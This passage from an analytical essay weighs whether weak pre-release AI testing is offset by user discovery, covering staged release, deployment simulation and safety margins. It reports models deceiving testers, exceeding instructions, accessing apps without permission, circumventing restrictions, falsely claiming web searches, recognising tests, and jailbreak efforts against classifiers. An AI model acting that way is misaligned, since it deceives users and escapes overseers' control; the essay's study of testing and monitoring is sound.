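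Other slow harms are easier to repair but can still be hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot's health advice raises its users' yearly risk of a treatable illness from 1 to 1.1 percent. Ten million users would have 10,000 extra cases a year, but no doctor could tell which patients would have stayed well without the chatbot. A trial would have to follow about 160,000 people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

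No developer is likely to run a trial that large before release, but a few doctors who read 500 of the chatbot's answers might spot the bad advice within a week. Weak testing would then matter even though the harm was neither fast nor irreversible, which refutes the conclusion. Better testing before release would not prevent a harm that only decades of use could reveal.

A defender could add "or hard to notice" to the exception. The conclusion would then hold, but a developer can't sort hidden capabilities by how noticeable they are, just as it can't sort them by how dangerous they are.

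### Learning without waiting for a failure

Feedback varies in speed and accuracy, and people can often improve it, though Wentworth's essay can make it sound as if trial and error either works or fails. A doctor who suspects lead poisoning can measure the lead in a patient's blood without waiting years for symptoms. Similarly, researchers may be able to turn a question about an AI model's long-term effects into one they can test in a month.

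People have to suspect a danger before they can test for it. A blood test for lead, for example, won't detect a different poison. Better feedback therefore helps more with a known danger that is hard to measure than with one nobody has imagined.

A developer may have only one chance to get a dangerous system right in real use, but it can study failures in many experiments beforehand. Aircraft engineers can set fire to an engine on the ground to learn how to handle an engine fire without endangering passengers. AI researchers can likewise train a small model to deceive its users and then see whether their monitoring catches it.

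This is a good answer to pessimism about trial and error, but it doesn't support relying on users. If people can't risk a failure after release, they have to learn about it before release. The experiments also have weaknesses. A defence that works on a small model in a laboratory may not work on a larger one in use, and a company under commercial pressure can ignore a laboratory failure more easily than a public disaster.

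Max Harms, another alignment researcher, defends a modest version of trial and error in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), which asks whether a very careful team could start with an AI that mostly accepts human correction and gradually make it more reliable. Harms groups Wentworth's difficulties into three and guesses that the chance of disaster is 25 percent from a jump in capabilities, 50 percent from deception, and 70 percent from confusion about what to aim for. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent.

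Harms presents the numbers as thinking out loud and considers such a project reckless. Harms and Wentworth disagree about whether it would certainly fail. The estimate shouldn't reassure a developer who relies on users, because it assumes interpretability specialists, strict security and close monitoring, and even then the team would probably fail.

Harms also asks whether many other fields make progress despite similar problems. A commenter replies that they mostly don't, unless they have some way around the difficulty. Markets can provide one, but only if a reasonable share of customers can recognise a problem.

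This condition helps separate the harms users will find from those they won't. When a model has millions of users, it can be enough for a tiny share of them to recognise a harm. But if nobody can recognise it from their own experience, as with the slightly higher risk of illness, adding more users won't help unless somebody collects and compares their records.

### Decisions that depend on test results

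A company uses test results to decide whether to release a model and how to protect it. METR points out that withdrawing a model from the public stops outsiders from misusing it through the company's service, and that stopping internal use ends the risks of that use. But once a model is trained, somebody may steal its weights even if nobody is using it.

Suppose a weak test makes a dangerous model look harmless, so the company gives it only ordinary security, and its weights have a 1 percent chance of being stolen each month. If the company holds the weights for three months before release and users take another eight months to discover the danger, the chance of theft by then is about 10 percent. If a better test had led the company to adopt security that cut the monthly chance to 0.1 percent, the total would have been about 1 percent. Because theft is irreversible, this case again only widens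 the exception.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. If the tests had badly understated Astra's abilities, OpenAI would have had less reason to take these steps before release.

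Test results also affect how quickly a developer can respond to problems after release. In the bank-letter example, the developer stopped the fraud five days after learning about it. Suppose it could act that quickly only because an earlier test had prompted it to build a filter for fraudulent letters. Without that test, it might need 60 days to build the filter, and victims would lose $1.8 million instead of $700,000.

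This is a serious problem for the argument, which assumes that someone can correct the model. How well a company can do that depends partly on its preparations, which depend partly on its tests. Weak testing can therefore undermine the response that is supposed to make up for it. The fraud is neither instant nor irreversible for society, so this refutes the argument's conclusion rather than just widening its exception.

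A company could depend less on its tests by protecting every new model as if it were dangerous, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But strong protections cost money and inconvenience honest users, so a company is unlikely to apply all of them to every model.

Regulators may rely on the same tests. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The company also has a Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the laws' thresholds for computing power. A company can follow both frameworks carefully and still mislead a regulator if its tests missed an ability.

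Suppose a regulator accepts a company's finding that a model has little hacking ability and decides to spend the year inspecting a competitor instead. If users discover six months later that the model is better at hacking than reported, the company can correct its report in a day, but the regulator can't recover the six months. What happened during those months determines whether this example refutes the conclusion. If the regulator only wasted staff time, the harm was neither fast nor irreversible, but it may also have been too small to matter much.

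METR also argues that if only the company and a few malicious users know that a model can make completely realistic photographs, everyone else is easier to fool because they don't know to be suspicious of images they see online. METR accepts that secrecy can sometimes improve security, so a company may have reason to withhold details. But the company can't warn anyone about an ability that its tests didn't find.

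### The release OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

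OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people asked without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain added that development should be safe inside the company as well as after release.

GPT-6.1 Astra's problems were mainly in its behaviour, not hidden capabilities. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. Testing only its abilities might have made it look like an excellent product. An agent that can work for hours without supervision is more useful if it stays within its instructions and more dangerous if it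 doesn't.

Users would probably have discovered some of this behavior. A person who sees an agent open an application without permission may well complain. Deception is harder to catch, because a person who believes an agent's false report that it has finished a task has no reason to complain. OpenAI could have withdrawn the model after release, since it would have run on the company's servers, but by then customers would have given it real work and access to real accounts.

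The case is therefore good evidence that testing can change what a company does, but weaker evidence of how much harm the decision prevented. Nobody knows what the model would have done with millions of users or how quickly OpenAI would have responded. The harm might have been slow and repairable, and the tests would then have been valuable in a case where, according to the argument, weak testing doesn't matter. If an agent had deleted a company's only copy of its records, the harm would have been irreversible, at least for that company.

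A developer also learns more from a bad result on a test like this than from a good one. Deceiving testers shows that a model can and will deceive people in at least some situations, whereas a model that behaves well may be reliable or may have recognised that it was being tested. If OpenAI's tests had been weaker, GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed, giving the company a false reason for confidence.

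OpenAI soon had a replacement. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, with sections on deception and on the use of the new models inside the company. The delay probably cost OpenAI some revenue, but that loss is modest compared with withdrawing a faulty agent after thousands of businesses have begun to depend on it.

OpenAI itself chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, just as it had chosen to release the flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025 despite some testers' misgivings. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. An outside authority would also need good test results, and it would have even less opportunity than the company's staff to notice what the tests had missed.

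## Can limited release or simulated use reveal the same things more safely?

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it avoided any harm from public use but gave up whatever it would have learned from it. A developer that wants to avoid some of the harm and still learn some of what public use would reveal can give the model to a small group first, or simulate public use before anyone outside the company has the model.

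### What a smaller group changes

A staged release exposes fewer people to a model at first, but it also slows the discovery of hidden capabilities. Suppose each user of a hosted model has a chance r per day of discovering and reporting a hidden capability, and the capability causes an average harm of h per user per day. With N users, discovery takes 1/(rN) days on average, so the average harm before discovery is hN × 1/(rN) = h/r. This doesn't depend on the number of users, because a smaller group slows the harm and the discovery equally.

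A limited release reduces only the harm done after the capability is discovered. If the developer needs R days to respond, the capability does a further hNR of harm in that time, which increases with the number of users, N.

For example, suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of discovering the capability each day (r) and loses a tenth of a cent a day to it (h), and the developer takes five days to respond (R). Ten million users would take about two and a half hours on average to discover the capability. They would lose about $1,000 in that time and another $50,000 while the developer responds. A thousand users would take 1,000 days on average, losing about $1,000 before the discovery and $5 afterwards. A one-month trial with a thousand users would have only a 3 percent chance of finding the capability, so the developer would probably go on to release the model widely with it still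 hidden.

Choosing users carefully can change both r and h. If the thousand users are specialists who are a hundred times as likely to recognise the capability, they have a 95 percent chance of discovering it within a month. If the developer also turns away people who might misuse the model, h falls. For catastrophic misuse, the ratio of honest to malicious users matters more than the total number of users.

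### GPT-2 in four sizes

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, starting with a 124-million-parameter model in February and ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Anyone could download each model once it was released. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

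Much of what OpenAI learned about GPT-2 came from four research partners, which had private access to the full model before its release. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size, and the small difference between the top two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

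The public stages were less informative about misuse. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* notes that skilled attackers are especially hard to observe. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse therefore did little to show that skilled attackers, who worried OpenAI most, weren't misusing the model.

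Releasing smaller versions of a model first has other weaknesses. A small version can't reveal an ability that only the large one has. Other groups can also replicate the large version before its release. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

A leak can end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days, whereas serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or years.

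### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The company had not explicitly trained the model to hack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

The testers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. To get more varied results, they ran many copies of the model and assigned each a different file. They also gave the model known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

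Anthropic's testers had found the surprising ability before any outsider had the model. The limited release was mainly meant to give defenders time. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. The defenders' head start may have been shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them, since AISLE soon showed that cheap public models could find some of the same flaws.

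Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes both as the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities, and send them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations.

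Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that effectively removes the safeguards, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use one on a large scale.

Like refusals, the safeguards limit what the public can discover, because Fable 5 passes on most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic at least tells users when this happens.

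The company covered so much biology because of a test result. It had tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Models of this class beat specialised ones without explicit training for the task. The test used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. Most people would not have had the data or been able to tell that the answers were good.

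Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A developer can evidently withdraw a popular hosted model at short notice. It is less clear whether a discovery by users prompted the order, because the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to the company's statement in Willison's *13th June 2026* (2026).

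### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides better evidence that limited use can reveal what tests miss. It describes a model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. A limited group inside the company used the model under monitoring.

The model behaved in ways existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. It could also take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved.

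OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

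The replays are a weaker check than they may seem, because the model doesn't make the same choices every time. If it doesn't misbehave in a replay, the training may have worked, or the model may just have chosen differently that time.

Limited use also carried risks. One of the model's actions put material on the public internet. OpenAI quickly reversed it, but outsiders had already seen the material and used it in their own work. The material happened to be a useful research result, but if it had been confidential data, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

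A small group found these failures because the staff gave the model long tasks, where the failures were fairly common. The same group could easily have missed something that happens once in a million sessions.

### Do trusted users resemble everyone else?

A few hundred trusted users are too few to represent the public. If 300 typical users see no sign of a capability, then by the rule of three, up to 1 percent of all users could still encounter it, or 100,000 people in ten million. A test group is even less likely to include people with rare knowledge. If ten users in a million are engineers who know an old factory machine's terminology, a random group of 300 has about a 0.3 percent chance of including one.

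Trusted users also test a model for their own purposes. The early customers whose comments Anthropic published with Fable 5 had tried it on tasks such as programming, contract review and financial analysis. They wanted to know whether it could do their work and had no reason to test how well it could deceive pensioners.

How closely trusted customers resemble criminals depends on the field. Security specialists look for flaws much as attackers do, and they can use Mythos 5 with fewer refusals than the public gets. A developer should learn a good deal from their findings about what a skilled attacker could achieve. Virologists have the knowledge of a dangerous attacker but little reason to ask for a weapon, so the developer would have to request that test. No group of trusted customers obviously resembles people who commit fraud or harassment. A pilot with a few hundred advertising agencies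 would probably not have revealed what people would do with Grok's image editor.

Trusted users are more likely to report what they find, since the developer knows who they are and they have less to hide. But they may not report embarrassing results if they think the developer could end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose the early users instead. Users would then worry less about losing access, and the board could bring in a wider range of people.

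Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving customers one at a time, because of security concerns. Officials who choose customers for security will probably favour established organisations, which reduces exposure but leaves out many of the people most likely to try something strange.

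### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer with an existing product already has a record of what the public asks. In July 2026, OpenAI researchers described a way to use it, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
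2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the method for measuring each, and use its rate in the simulation as the forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Suppose someone asked the old model to find three train fares and add them up. The researchers remove the old reply, the new model writes its own, and another model checks whether the new model made up a fare and claimed to have looked it up. The person who asked never sees the new reply, so a bad one can't mislead them.

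Simulated conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9 percent of sessions from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, the API, the programming tool Codex and conversations with attached files.

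### How good were the forecasts?

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

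A developer may care more about whether a problem will grow or shrink. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older method, which tests each model on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The older method covers only prohibited content, such as hate and extremism. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 92 percent of cases and the older method in 54 percent.

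| Test | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of larger changes, prohibited content | 12 of 13 correct | Older method: 7 of 13 |
| Direction of all changes, prohibited content | 20 of 27 correct | Older method: 16 of 27 |
| Closer forecast of GPT-5.4's rates, prohibited content | 6 of 9 kinds | Older method: 3 of 9 |
| Closer forecast of GPT-5.4's rates, all misbehaviour | 11 of 20 kinds | Assuming no change: 9 of 20 |
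| The same, larger changes only | 8 of 11 kinds | Assuming no change: 3 of 11 |

The gap between 92 and 54 percent is based on only 13 cases. Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremism, where its tests found no failures in any of the models, so it predicted no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the older method in seven.

The simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It did better than that assumption when rates changed a lot and worse when they barely changed. This is still useful because a developer mainly needs warning of large changes, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

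The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the simulation predicted a fall when the rate actually rose. The team traced most of the error to differences between the simulated setup and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

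The same behaviour is also the best evidence that the method can find something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it. A developer using the method at the time could have known about the behaviour before the public did. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts weren't strictly made before release. The team registered a first set in March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered new forecasts in April before looking at the results. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the older method.

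Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In a test, this version correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its forecasts of how often a behavior would occur were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for forecasts based on recent private data.

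Simulation is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of its tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. When the imitating model had a copy of the original code, records of past responses and other aids, a model trying to pick out the real session was right only about half the time.

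### Old requests and common behaviour

Deployment simulation depends on what people asked an earlier model. Few people keep asking a model to do something it always fails at, so their old conversations may contain no request that would reveal a new ability. If nobody trusted the last model with a week-long project, replaying its conversations won't show how the next one handles such a project. The users who got GPT-3 to reason step by step had invented a new way of asking, so a simulation based on earlier conversations would have missed this ability unless somebody had already tried asking that way.

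The method therefore works best for a small improvement to a popular product. A company launching its first model has no conversations to replay. The conversations OpenAI excluded also matter, because someone running a large criminal operation may well prefer the API to the ordinary chat window.

Simulations can also miss rare behaviour. With 700,000 conversations, the team expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour reliably only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. At a billion replies a day, slightly rarer misbehaviour would still occur more than 28,000 times a day. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

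Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the distortion, citing Jones and colleagues' work on forecasting rare behaviour. But more samples won't help if the records don't include an expert's dangerous request. Even if they do, the model that checks the answers has to be able to identify what makes the reply dangerous. A false claim about a web search is much easier to spot than a correct improvement to a laboratory procedure.

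### Having one model explore another

A developer can have a model invent new requests instead of depending on old ones. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) calls the model that invents the tasks the "scientist" and the model that attempts them the "subject". The same model can fill both roles.

The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of them, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It discards any proposal too similar to tasks it has already tried. Otherwise the subject attempts the tasks several times, and the program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness. The results go into the archive, which the scientist uses for ideas in the next round.

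In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o both proposed tasks and attempted them. Over 5,000 rounds, it came up with 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each, ranging from legal questions to code and puzzles. It solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to follow three simple instructions for changing a sentence. About a fifth of its proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

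The choice of model to act as scientist made a large difference. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet explored GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echoes. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists. This recovers some of the variety that a large public provides, although models that learned from similar text may overlook the same things.

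Human reviewers considered 92 percent of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, which had an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of reported successes that were real with the share of real successes that the scorer found. The reviewers and the scorer agreed less on very difficult tasks, and the scorer was slightly too generous.

The paper highlights a task in which GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views, and presents the answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But no object could fit those views, because the front view, a square four units high with a three-unit-high triangle on top, implies a height of seven units, while the side view gives five. Neither the scientist nor the subject seems to have detected the mismatch.

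The method is thus weakest on tasks that are hard to judge, which probably include the most dangerous ones. The experiments also covered only single written answers, so they could not have found an ability that needs tools or hundreds of attempts, such as finding the 26-year-old FreeBSD bug, which took a purpose-built scanner. A stronger scientist with better tools might build such a scanner, but that would require a much larger search than the paper's. Lu and colleagues recommend adding their method to existing safety tests, not replacing them.

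### Testing again and leaving a margin

None of these methods can test a model with a technique that nobody has invented yet. A developer can deal with later improvements by repeating its tests after release, as Clymer recommends, and by adding a safety buffer to the results.

The less often a developer tests a model, the larger the safety margin it needs. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, the testers' methods understate its ability by up to 5 points, and new techniques can raise its score by as much as 2 points a month. If the developer tests every six months, it needs a margin of 5 + 2 × 6, or 17 points, and should add safeguards at a score of 43. Testing every two months would reduce the margin to 9 points and raise the score for adding safeguards to 51. Either margin would need to be larger to allow for the time the developer takes to respond.

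With an open-weight model, the margin has to cover every improvement for as long as people might misuse the model. In this example, the margin would be 77 points over three years, so no score would be low enough unless society's defences improved in the meantime.

Progress can also be much faster than two points a month, as Z.ai found when further training improved its GLM model's hacking. A margin based on gradual improvements in prompts and scaffolds would not have covered that improvement.

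OpenAI's commitments have moved in this direction. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins", which AI Lab Watch had found missing from the Preparedness Framework, but doesn't specify how large they should be. As an example, OpenAI gives the kind of precaution it took with ChatGPT agent, which allows for uncertainty in current tests but includes no specific margin for techniques developed later.

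OpenAI also says its risk assessments may continue after deployment and draw on monitoring and incidents, but its framework sets no timetable for repeating tests. The company does promise to record the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. If those conditions included a major advance in scaffolding, for example, such an advance could prompt a new test.

For one kind of harm, manipulation such as election interference, the framework comes close to relying on what happens after release. OpenAI believes that monitoring and similar measures may address this harm better than evaluating models beforehand, though it calls the approach exploratory. Manipulation depends heavily on how people use a model, but it can go unnoticed, and an election affected by it is hard to rerun.

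These commitments may soon change. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date, and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and promises to use it only for safety. It expects the records to help it recognise attacks spread over many requests. If someone discovers a dangerous use within a month of release, investigators can check whether others had already found it. If the discovery took eight months, as it did for anyone to report that GPT-OSS-20b was good at finding bugs, investigators would have records of only the last 30 days.
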